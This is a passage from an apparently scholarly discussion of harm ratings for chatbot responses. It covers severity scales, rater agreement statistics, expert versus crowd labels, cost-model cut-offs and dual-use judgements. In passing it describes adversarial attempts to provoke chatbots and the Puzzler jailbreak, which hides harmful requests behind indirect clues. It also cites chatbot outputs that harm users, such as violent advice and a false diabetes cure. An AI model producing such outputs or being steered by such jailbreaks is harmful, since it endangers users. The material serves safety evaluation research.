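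The severity levels are defined by events, so raters have to imagine what would happen if someone acted on the response. The labels also differ from ordinary usage, since a single killing counts as only "moderate". A rater who relied on the everyday meaning of "severe" would choose a different level from one who followed the definitions.

The guidelines give examples of the severity levels in each category. For insults, swearing at someone is minor, an influential person insulting a whole group is moderate, and an organised campaign of defamation that ends in violence is severe. For economic crime, leaving a restaurant without paying is minor, a fake investment scheme with large losses is moderate, and fraud that endangers a national economy is severe. Some categories don't use the full scale; for example, copyright has no severe level and human trafficking has no minor one.

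The border between minor and moderate harm is unclear even in the guidelines. They define minor harm as breaking no law, but they rate leaving a restaurant without paying as minor, although it is illegal. In another worked example, a response advises a pupil to beat up a schoolmate with an iron rod. The guidelines rate this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, although it is plainly an assault and could require both doctors and the police. One rater could call the tip about expenses minor because it resembles the unpaid restaurant bill, and another could call it moderate because it is illegal.

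#### How well a model learned the levels

The researchers trained a moderation model on these labels. It sorts responses into safe and unsafe and assigns a severity level to the unsafe ones. They reported its results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the minor level, recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of responses with the gold label "minor" that the model also labels "minor". Precision is the share of the model's "minor" labels that match the gold label.

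| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The model reproduces the safe/unsafe labels well but the minor level badly. An F1 score only measures how well the model's output matches the labels, so the same low score could come from a model that judges severity poorly or from unreliable labels. If raters settled every borderline case between minor and moderate by tossing a coin, even a model that placed all these cases correctly would match their labels only about half the time.

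The rarity of the minor label also lowers its F1 score. The model wrongly applied the label to 1.17% of the other responses, which, combined with its precision and recall, implies that only about 3% of the test responses had that label. If 20% had been minor, the same recall and false alarm rate would have raised precision to 0.91 and F1 to 0.62, but the model would still have missed more than half of the minor cases.

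To test whether the labels or the model are at fault, a second group of people could label the same responses and have their F1 calculated against the first group's labels. The main problem would be the labels if people also scored about 0.49 on the minor level, and the model if they scored 0.90. Ji, Hong and colleagues give overall agreement figures, such as 85.1% between crowdworkers and the quality control team, but none for each severity level. The second group would also have to work without help. In the original project, GPT-4 suggested a label and explained its reasoning before the rater decided, so raters could have agreed with each other just by accepting its suggestions.

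### From severity to a score

A scale with more levels records more about each response, but raters also have more ways to use it differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, describe this with a model in three parts. An item $i$, such as a picture or a response, has a true severity $V_i$. Rater $j$ perceives this severity in a personal way, which the model writes as $V_i^j = f_j(V_i)$. The rater then picks a score $S_{ij}$, and the chance that this score is at least $k$ is

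$$M_{jk}(V_i^j) = P(S_{ij} \ge k \mid V_i^j)$$

A rater's chance of giving a response a particular score or higher never falls as the perceived severity rises. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 4, a rater has a 95% chance of scoring a certain response 1 or higher, a 70% chance of scoring it 2 or higher, a 40% chance of scoring it 3 or higher and a 10% chance of scoring it 4. The chance of a score of exactly 2 is then $0.70 - 0.40 = 0.30$. If researchers count scores of 3 or higher as harmful, this rater has a 40% chance of marking the response harmful.

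A second rater might perceive the same severity but keep high scores for extreme cases, and so have only a 15% chance of giving the response 3 or more. A third might use the scale as the first does but find the response less serious, and also have a 15% chance. Researchers see only the scores, which look the same for the second and third raters. Clearer descriptions of each score might lead the second rater to score like the first, but they would do little to change the third rater's view of what is serious.

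#### Two measures of how raters use a scale

Nobody can observe true severity, so Mishra and colleagues compare scores with a reference that marks each item safe or unsafe. One version of the reference comes from trained raters who follow written guidelines, and the other comes from the crowd raters outside the group under study. The researchers then calculate two measures for each group, both between 0 and 1.

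Monotonic precision area shows whether items are more likely to be unsafe with each step up the scale. For each score, the researchers calculate the percentage of items with that score that the reference marks unsafe. The measure is high if this percentage rises steadily from low scores to high ones, and it is reduced when a higher score has a smaller percentage of unsafe items than a lower one.

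Weighted recall area measures how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with no credit for ties. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 does badly because most comparisons are ties.

A group can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The researchers applied both to image ratings collected much as Wang and colleagues collected theirs. Measured against the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but their weighted recall area was similar to other groups'. For example, on sexual images, monotonic precision area was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for White raters, while weighted recall area was 0.62 and 0.64. Latinx raters separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as White raters did, but a higher score from them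 less reliably indicated that the trained raters would call an image unsafe.

When the reference came from the rest of the crowd, groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures, but this was not the case when it came from the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective view misses some of what Black raters perceive, and that the written guidelines may cover it better. This is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it because they measure only how well a group fits a chosen reference. The researchers warn against using them to exclude groups that fit poorly.

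They repeated the analysis on 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had a lower monotonic precision area. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results, perhaps because they knew the slang on the websites the comments came from. Neither dataset contains chatbot responses, so the differences between groups may not carry over to harm ratings of a policy's responses.

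### Where researchers cut the scale

To calculate a harm rate from severity scores, researchers have to choose a cut-off and count every response at or above it as harmful. In the invented example below, two raters score five responses from 0 to 4, and a cost model scores the same responses.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about common phone scams | 1 | 0 | −2.0 |
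| Rude joke about a boss | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Vague tip about expense fraud | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Cruel insult aimed at a named colleague | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Full script for a fake investment scheme | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Harm rate (3 or more, or cost above zero)** | **60%** | **20%** | **60%** |

The raters put the responses in the same order, including the tie, but rater B scores everything one point lower. With a cut-off of 3, the cost model's labels match rater A's on every response but differ from rater B's on two of the five, which makes the model's harm rate 40 percentage points higher than rater B's. The model therefore looks either perfect or badly miscalibrated, depending on which rater supplies the gold labels.

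The measures from the previous example wouldn't reveal the problem. If the reference marks the last three responses unsafe, both raters have a weighted recall area of 1.00 and a monotonic precision area of 0.67. Both put the responses in the right order, but the second value is below 1 because each rater leaves one score unused. However, in a simulation by Mishra and colleagues, raters who lowered only some of their scores of 2 or more had a lower weighted recall area, while their monotonic precision area hardly changed. This probably left more unsafe items with the same scores as safe ones, whereas a rater who is equally lenient about everything keeps the items just as far apart.

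The cut-off can also hide or exaggerate the effect of safety training. Suppose training makes the expense tip and the insult slightly milder, so both raters lower their scores for these two responses by one point. Rater A's harm rate falls from 60% to 20% because both scores cross the cut-off, while rater B's stays at 20% because neither does.

#### What a cut-off discards

A cost model gives a continuous score, and comparing it with harmful/harmless labels discards much of the information in that score. If training lowers the cost of one response from 6 to 1, the response still counts as harmful, so the harm rate doesn't change. If another response goes from 0.2 to −0.2, it counts as a complete success, even though a change that small could easily come from slightly different wording.

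Labeling responses only as harmless or harmful also hides the size of disagreements. If raters call a response harmless, a cost of 0.1 counts as the same error as a cost of 6. Researchers can keep more of this information by checking whether costs rise with the raters' severity scores, for example with a rank correlation. In the table, that correlation would be perfect for both raters. But it would not show the cutoff between harmless and harmful for either the raters or the cost model, so it can't replace the comparison of harm rates.

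#### Why a cost of zero may not match the cut-off

Training labels set a cost model's zero point, so a model trained under a strict rule like PKU-SafeRLHF's should give even a slightly harmful response a cost above zero. If the people who later evaluate the policy use a severity scale and count only scores of 3 or more as harmful, their standard is more lenient. Slightly harmful responses will then have positive costs but harmless gold labels, even if the cost model works as intended and the raters follow their instructions.

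For example, suppose the raters' cut-off corresponds to a cost of 1, the cost model's cut-off is 0, and 120 of a policy's 1,000 responses have costs between the two. Even if the cost model ranks every response correctly, it will disagree with the raters on 12% of them, and its harm rate will be 12 points too high. If only 20 responses fall in this range after safety training, its harm rate will be 2 points too high. The cost model then overstates the policy's improvement by 10 points, purely because the two cut-offs differ.

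Ji, Hong and colleagues asked people to grade question-answer pairs for safety, with lower grades for more dangerous pairs and grades of 3 or below counting as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, matching the raters' cut-off. The researchers took this as evidence that the cost of a single response is meaningful even without another response to compare it with.

More projects should do this check. But the safe/unsafe labels that fixed the zero point came from the same project as the grades, so the two cut-offs were likely to match. A team that uses this cost model with its own raters and scale would have to repeat the check. The cut-offs also match only on average. Costs vary among responses with the same grade, so some near the border will still fall on the wrong side of zero.

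### Agreement on five points and on two

Raters usually agree more often when researchers merge the levels of a scale into two. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, tested language models in four Indian languages and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge how harmful the responses were. (The project is separate from IndicSafe, despite the similar name.) The judge's scale runs from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. To check it, native speakers scored 100 responses in each language on the same scale. The researchers then calculated Cohen's kappa between the human scores and the judge's, first for the five scores and then with scores of 3 or more counting as unsafe:

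| Language | Kappa, five scores | Kappa, safe/unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 |

For Bengali, the paper's table gives 0.89 for the safe/unsafe comparison, but its text gives 0.84, which would be hardly any gain over the five-score value. All of these figures compare people with a language model, so they don't show how well two human raters would agree.

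Kappa rises here because merging the scores removes some disagreements. A person who gives a response 4 no longer disagrees with a judge that gives it 5. A 1 and a 2 also become the same label, so confusion between refusals and harmless answers, which was very common in the Appen studies, no longer counts as disagreement. But the people and the judge are no more accurate than before. Merging can also lower kappa if most disagreements are at the cut-off, because those disagreements remain and chance agreement is usually higher with two labels than with five.

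Mondal and colleagues take the higher figures as support for using the judge in place of human raters. However, their reported attack success rates for each model count only scores of 4 and 5, while their agreement check also counts a 3 as unsafe. For Punjabi, the judge and the human raters agreed perfectly with the cut-off at 3, but the judge counted 72% of a sample of 100 responses as successful attacks, and the human raters counted 68%. If both results come from the same sample, the judge and the raters probably disagreed about whether some responses deserved a 3 or a 4.

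## Experts, trained raters and the public

Once researchers have chosen a question and a scale, they still have to choose who answers. Suppose a chatbot tells a user with a cough to take twice the usual dose of a codeine syrup, and adds a joke about people from the user's home town. A pharmacist can judge whether the dose is dangerous. A rater trained on the company's safety rules can judge whether they let a chatbot recommend doses at all. People from the town can best judge whether the joke is insulting. (Companies usually call such rules a safety policy, which is unrelated to the policy that a developer trains.)

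An expert can settle questions of fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous or a chemical recipe would work, but not how much danger is acceptable. A trained rater can settle whether a response breaks a written rule, if the rule covers the case, but not whether the rule is good. Members of the public can say whether a response insults or frightens people like them, but most won't know which doses are dangerous, and a general sample may include few of the people a response affects.

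Researchers often call both pharmacists and a company's safety staff "experts", although they have different kinds of authority.

### Three psychiatrists

Mental health is a demanding test for expert raters because they have to judge facts and values together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, covering ten risks, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and harsh treatment of ADHD, at three levels of severity and three degrees of directness. For example, a user with a drinking problem might hint at it or describe it outright. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

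The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, two about harm and six about quality. The rubric described each score in words, so for severity of harm, 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely and 5 meant no foreseeable harm. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes and then worked alone, without knowing which model had written a response. They produced 8,640 ratings, and afterwards each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

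| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

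Under the guideline that Jafari and colleagues used, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every single-rater value is well below that. The psychiatrists may still have rated harm similarly. Most responses apparently scored near the harmless end of the scale, and an ICC is low when responses are so alike. Rater C's averages were 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and rater A's were within about 0.7 points of those.

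The negative alpha for boundaries could come from a constant difference in how strictly the psychiatrists scored. Jafari and colleagues take it as a sign that one rater scored high when the others scored low. But if one psychiatrist gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1 even though neither psychiatrist's scores varied. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists' scores had a weak tendency to rise and fall together.

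#### Disagreement about suicide and self-harm

To find where the psychiatrists differed most, the researchers calculated the average distance of each response's three ratings from their mean. This distance is 0.44 for ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. It averaged 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

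Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts disagreed most on the cases most important to safety. Their table puts responses about hallucinations marginally higher, at 0.602, though these are also high-risk cases. The figures appear to pool all eight factors, so they include disagreements about warmth and disclaimers as well as harm.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) also found large disagreements among clinicians, who rated how safely chatbots dealt with simulated users. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "Best Practice" from one and "High Potential for Harm" from the other, which accounted for 27.5% of 229 disagreements.

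#### Three clinical outlooks

In the interviews, the psychiatrists had different ideas of what a good response does. Rater A put safety first and passed most responses that avoided active harm, even if they did little good. Rater B cared most about whether a person would keep talking and seek help, and so considered a safe but cold response a failure. Rater C stressed cultural context and wanted chatbots to be open about their limits, since they can't know a user's circumstances. Their average scores across all factors were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

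The biggest gap was on boundaries, where rater A averaged 3.82 and rater C 2.13. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, because hardly any reminded the user that the advice came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The wording of the rubric probably contributed to this disagreement, though Jafari and colleagues call it an irreducible conflict of values. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role, which supports rater C's strictness. A score of 2 was for responses that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that had no disclaimer but didn't overstep fits neither description. With a clearer rubric, both psychiatrists could have known how to score such a response, even if they still disagreed about what chatbots should say.

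Another problem is that the researchers take rater C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more potential harm than the others, although 5 is the safest score in the rubric. If C followed the rubric, C saw less harm than the others, and the rater with the strictest scores overall would produce the lowest harm rate. If C read the scale in reverse, C considered nearly every response life-threatening, which is hard to believe of these chatbots.

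#### The limits of three raters

The study had only one rater for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of outlook from other differences between the raters. Rater A had four years of clinical experience, compared with 13 for B and eight for C. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency in a rater's own judgments. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people often explain their past decisions inaccurately. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur and ask for replication with other panels.

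They later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, according to *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, but an informal poll can't show why people disagreed.

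### Crowd raters and trust-and-safety experts

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared crowd raters with trust-and-safety experts, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety testing. Both groups had labelled the chatbot's last message in each of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. The labels covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and company-specific guidelines.

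*A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation* (2024) uses ratings from 104 of 123 crowd raters from the United States, leaving out 19 whose answers looked careless. One expert labelled each conversation and five others then checked the label, so the six experts' judgements were not independent.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% |
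| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% |

The crowd majority and the experts disagreed on 34% of conversations, and the table can't show which group was correct. Measured against the experts' labels, the crowd majority caught 20 of every 50 unsafe conversations, a sensitivity of 0.40, with a specificity of 0.92. Measured against the crowd majority's labels, the experts had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.61.

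Agreement between crowd raters and experts on the reasons for their ratings, measured with a version of kappa for comparing two groups, was 0.40 for political affiliation and 0.31 for harmful content, but only 0.13 for company-specific guidelines. Both groups cited the guidelines about equally often but for different conversations. For example, the experts marked a cheerful exchange about Fourth of July fireworks as unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. The public could hardly be expected to know that rule.

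Unfamiliar rules can't explain all of the disagreement. In conversations about gender and sexism, agreement between the experts and the crowd was only 0.08, although crowd raters were fairly consistent there. The experts cited bias about gender or sexuality 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the crowd. The crowd more often objected to harmful advice and to the chatbot accepting abuse from a user.

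Ratings also depend on who is in the crowd. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies enthusiastically. The experts marked this as unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters but only 44% of White raters, so a mostly White panel could easily have rated it safe.

Wang and colleagues describe such differences as a "divergence in expertise" and suggest using experts' labels for company rules and crowd labels for more general ideas of safety. That division follows from the different kinds of authority the two groups have. But the study's data don't cover the experts' backgrounds, so it can't show whether their views on bias came from training, company rules or their own experience.

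### Language models and the average of 112 raters

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the same conversations to compare language models with the share of 112 crowd raters who marked each conversation unsafe. GPT-4's safe/unsafe labels had a correlation of 0.59 with this share, compared with 0.51 for the median individual rater. The average of three randomly chosen raters had a higher correlation than GPT-4, at 0.72.

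The findings about the raters still matter, even though GPT-4 is long out of date. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.95. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, this implies a correlation of only about 0.25 between two individual raters.

GPT-4 also differed from the crowd in systematic ways. It rated 27 conversations as safe that most raters marked unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot gave harmless-looking advice on a subject such as medicine or law. It rated 21 conversations as unsafe that most raters marked safe, and 15 of these involved a stereotype or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. The trust-and-safety experts differed from the crowd in much the same way, as they were more concerned about bias and less concerned about advice. GPT-4 might therefore have looked more accurate if the researchers had tested it against the experts.

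### The argument that a gold label exists

The usual case for treating combined human ratings as the truth has three premises:

1. Under the developer's safety rules, each response has one correct harm rating.
2. Raters perceive that rating with some error.
3. Averaging the ratings, or taking a majority vote, removes the error.

If all of these hold, enough ratings will give the correct label.

A single correct rating is most plausible when the rules depend on a fact. If the rules forbid dangerous doses, raters can use pharmacology to settle the codeine example. A single correct rating is less plausible when the rules rely on words like "appropriate", or when the harm depends on who is asking. Rater B said the same response might suit one patient and harm another, and each psychiatrist may imagine a different patient. There could still be a correct rating, such as the average harm across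 everyone likely to send that prompt, but no rater can observe it. A developer could reduce this disagreement by describing the intended users to raters.

Raters do make mistakes, as the 19 careless crowd raters show. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which covers prompts rather than responses, 27.5% of 225 prompts received a different safe/unsafe label when someone rated them again. Yet the combined labels were better for training a classifier than the dataset's original ones, so they held useful information despite the disagreements. But the argument works only if disagreement is mainly error, and rater B's objection to cold responses isn't a mistake about something rater A saw correctly.

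To see what averaging can remove, write the rating that rater $j$ gives response $i$ as

$$r_{ij} = h_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $h_i$ is the correct rating, $b_i$ is the group's average departure from it on that response, and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's own departure from the group's view. The average of $n$ ratings is then

$$\bar r_i = h_i + b_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_{ij}$$

If the raters work independently, the last term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but $b_i$ stays the same. Movva and colleagues argue that their raters' average is so reliable that human noise can't explain GPT-4's disagreements with it. They are right about $e_{ij}$, but a correlation of 0.95 between two halves of one crowd does not measure $b_i$. If the trust-and-safety experts applied the company's rules correctly, the crowd majority was wrong about 34% of conversations, and more raters of the same kind would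 not have helped.

An average can also describe a response in a way that no rater would accept. If two psychiatrists, raters A and C, give a response 4 and 2 for boundaries, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly too much direction. A majority vote avoids scores that nobody gave, but it doesn't show why the raters disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that a two-to-one vote could mean that the dissenting rater has a different threshold or misread the text.

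### Slips, unclear rules and differing values

Many researchers reply that disagreement often reflects people's values or gaps in the rules. *PluriHarms* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its 100 raters gave 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, and their disagreements varied systematically with traits such as education and experience of toxicity. Models also predicted the ratings better when adapted to individual raters. Random mistakes wouldn't be predictable like this. However, a rater who always misreads the instructions is also predictable, so the results show that the disagreements are stable but not that they are about values.

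Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to tell these causes apart in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They use only the labels, not raters' stated reasons, to infer the safety rules each person seems to follow. A language model identifies features of each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot. A simple program then searches for combinations of features that predict when a rater will choose "unsafe". The researchers compare these rules with ones inferred the same way from the experts' gold labels.

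They tested the method on GPT-4o, which they told to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. They then applied it to the crowd raters of the 350 conversations and found several kinds of disagreement:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's last message. This is a slip, and better training or quality control should reduce it.
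- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts' labels counted these responses as safe, but the rules didn't clearly cover them. The remedy is to clarify the rules.
- Some groups had different priorities. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to mark the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a difference in values, which clearer wording alone wouldn't remove.

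These categories are useful, but the labels don't always show which one applies. The millennials, for example, may have thought a chatbot has a duty to correct false claims, or may have read the misinformation question more broadly. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why, and that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. Their analysis seems to include all 123 raters, so some of the inferred rules may come from the 19 whom Wang and colleagues excluded as careless.

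Researchers could learn more by asking each rater both whether a response breaks the written rule and whether they consider it harmful. A rater who says the response follows the rule but is harmful understands the rule but disagrees with it. A rater who wrongly says the response breaks the rule may have misunderstood the rule, or the rule may be unclear.

#### Why developers still need one rule

Even if every disagreement were about values, the chatbot would still have to either give a response or withhold it. Jafari and colleagues suggest recording each expert's outlook and giving more weight to the outlooks that suit a product, such as a crisis line. They accept that this doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, which can't tell whether a user is in danger or just curious. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that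 a response counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This respects more people's objections, but it still applies a single strict standard.

The way a study settles disagreements between raters can noticeably change its harm rate. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harm to disabled people, reports a harm rate of 17.5% among the responses on which its raters agreed. A fifth rater then decided the 143 disputed cases and marked 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. A different fifth rater might have produced a different rate.

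A developer is entitled to decide what counts as harm, and once its rules are precise enough, a response can have a correct label under them. That label's correctness still depends on the developer's decision. Collecting more ratings can show whether people apply the rules consistently, but not whether the decision was right.

### What a gap from human ratings means

A cost model that perfectly reproduced the trust-and-safety experts' labels on the 350 conversations would disagree with the crowd majority on 34% of responses. Its harm rate would be 50%, compared with the crowd's 24%. How to interpret these figures depends on what the crowd's labels are supposed to represent.

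If the crowd's ratings are meant to apply the company's rules, and the experts know those rules best, then all of the measured gap comes from the crowd's errors and the true gap is zero. If the rules are unclear, there is no single true gap until someone clarifies them. A cost model that passes every change of subject could be perfect under one reading of the rules and wrong in hundreds of cases under another. If the groups differ in values, the 34% measures how far the cost model is from this crowd's view of harm. That isn't an error rate, but it may still be a good reason to change the rules.

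Researchers can also compare a cost model with the whole distribution of ratings instead of a single gold label. Let $p_i$ be the share of raters who mark response $i$ harmful. If the cost model is trained to predict this share, the gap over $n$ responses is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\sigma(C_i) - p_i\big|$$

where $\sigma(C_i)$ is the cost converted to a probability. Suppose 90% of raters mark one response harmful and 55% mark another. One cost model gives both a probability of 0.95, and a second gives them 0.90 and 0.55. Both match the majority vote perfectly, but $D$ is 0.225 for the first model and zero for the second. The first is far too confident about a response that divides people almost evenly.

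A distribution of ratings still contains the raters' mistakes. If everyone agrees on what counts as harm but each rater misses 15% of harmful responses, about 85% will mark a clearly harmful response correctly. A cost model that gives the response a 0.99 probability of being harmful then has a gap of 0.14, although the model is closer to the truth than the raters are. The distribution also depends on who the raters are. For the conversation about the lynching tree, $p_i$ would be 0.71 among the Black raters and 0.44 among the White raters.

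## Rating dual-use responses

Some of the hardest responses to rate contain dual-use content, information with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause harm. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how the motion sensors in burglar alarms work. The response explains that the sensors detect moving body heat and can miss people if they are badly placed. This could help a homeowner position an alarm properly, but it could also help a burglar choose a house with badly placed sensors.

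To label this response, a rater has to make four judgements:

- Intent: who is likely to ask this, and why?
- Correctness: is the information right?
- Uplift: how much more could someone do with this response than with what is freely available?
- Severity: how bad could the result be?

Two raters can agree on three of these judgements and still give opposite labels. Because a label records only the rater's conclusion, a researcher who sees only the labels can't tell which judgement the raters disagreed on.

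### How one judgement changes the label

A rough formula for the expected harm of giving the response to one user is

$$E = m \times c \times u \times L$$

where $m$ is the share of users asking who would misuse the information, $c$ is the probability that it is correct, $u$ is how much it raises a misuser's chance of success if it is correct, and $L$ is the loss if they succeed. Suppose the developer counts a response as harmful if $E$ is above £1. Rater A thinks that 1% of the people asking are burglars, that the information is 90% likely to be correct, that it raises a burglar's chance of success by 3 percentage points, and that a burglary costs £5,000. The other four raters each disagree with rater A about one number:

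| Rater | Differs from A on | Rater's view | Expected harm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | £1.35 | Harmful |
| B | Intent | 0.1% of people asking are burglars | £0.14 | Harmless |
| C | Correctness | 10% likely to be correct, because newer sensors work differently | £0.15 | Harmless |
| D | Uplift | Adds 0.2 points, because the alarm's manual gives the same warning | £0.09 | Harmless |
| E | Severity | A typical burglary costs £500 | £0.14 | Harmless |

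Real raters don't do this arithmetic, but the multiplication explains why their views can differ so much. If one rater's numbers are three times another's on all four judgements, their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of 81.

The formula fits information that people use against others. For advice that users follow themselves, correctness lowers the harm instead of raising it, since a wrong dose can be more dangerous than a right one. The formula also leaves out the benefit to homeowners, which some raters will weigh against the harm unless they are instructed not to.

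Written rules can settle some of these judgements in advance. PKU-SafeRLHF's strict rule, for example, sets the limit near zero instead of at £1. All five raters would therefore have to label the alarm response unsafe, even though four of them think the expected harm is tiny.

### The same responses under different rules

Other rules are more lenient about dual-use content. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) condenses a safety standard from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, for use by language models. In one version, the evaluator assumes good intent in ambiguous cases, except those involving child sexual exploitation, and allows general information that people could find with a search engine, but not obscure knowledge or plans with specific instructions. Under these rules, the alarm response would probably be rated safe.

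In CourtGuard, language models debate whether a response breaks a set of written rules. One model attacks the response, another defends it, and a third gives it two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the rules and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", 4 means "borderline" and anything lower means "safe". The danger score depends mainly on uplift, which is how much effort the third model estimates the response would save someone who wanted to cause harm. Savings above 60% count as high and savings below 30% as low. A reader of a single response can only guess at this percentage, so the thresholds are less precise than they look.

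Suleymanov and colleagues ran the system on 180 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, 101 of which had an unsafe label. Their published accuracy and recall make it possible to work out roughly how many labels changed in each direction:

| Model running the debate | Labelled safe, CourtGuard says unsafe | Labelled unsafe, CourtGuard says safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | About 18 of 79 | About 2 of 101 |
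| Llama-3-70B | About 6 of 79 | About 10 of 101 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, nearly all the changes were from safe to unsafe, which is surprising because PKU-SafeRLHF's own rule is so strict. The original raters may have rated answers safe when they were neutral in tone but could still help someone do harm. However, when Llama-3-70B ran the debate with the same rules and procedure, most changes were from unsafe to safe. At least some of the changes must therefore come from how the model applies the rules rather than from mistakes by the original raters.

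Suleymanov and colleagues are more confident. They argue that their system, CourtGuard, catches violations that human labellers missed, and they suggest using it to audit datasets. One of their examples comes from JailJudge, a dataset for testing whether attacks on language models succeeded. In it, a response recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The dataset's label is "safe", but CourtGuard marks the response unsafe because it presents false information as fact. CourtGuard's label seems right, since someone might give up effective treatment. The harm comes from the false claim, so a rater who looked only for dangerous instructions could easily have missed it.

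The other example is less clear. A user asks for a fake news article that would cause panic, and the response cheerfully offers to help but contains no article. The original label is "safe", which makes sense if harm depends on uplift, because the response gives the user nothing to publish. CourtGuard marks it unsafe because MLCommons' rules also forbid encouraging or endorsing a crime. Each label is reasonable under its own definition of harm.

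Three annotators applying the MLCommons rules also found some responses harder to label than others. The responses came from nine sources, mostly methods of attacking language models. All three annotators agreed on 87.7% of responses on average, but on only 64% of those from Puzzler, an attack that replaces a harmful request with indirect clues. Fleiss' kappa for the Puzzler responses was 0.475. A response to such clues can look like a neutral answer to an odd question, so the label may depend on whether the annotator works out what the user is really asking for.

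### Judging intent from the prompt alone

The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* had to infer intent without seeing any response. For each prompt in the paper's dataset, AIMS, an annotator wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers then merged the four points into two labels, safe and harmful.

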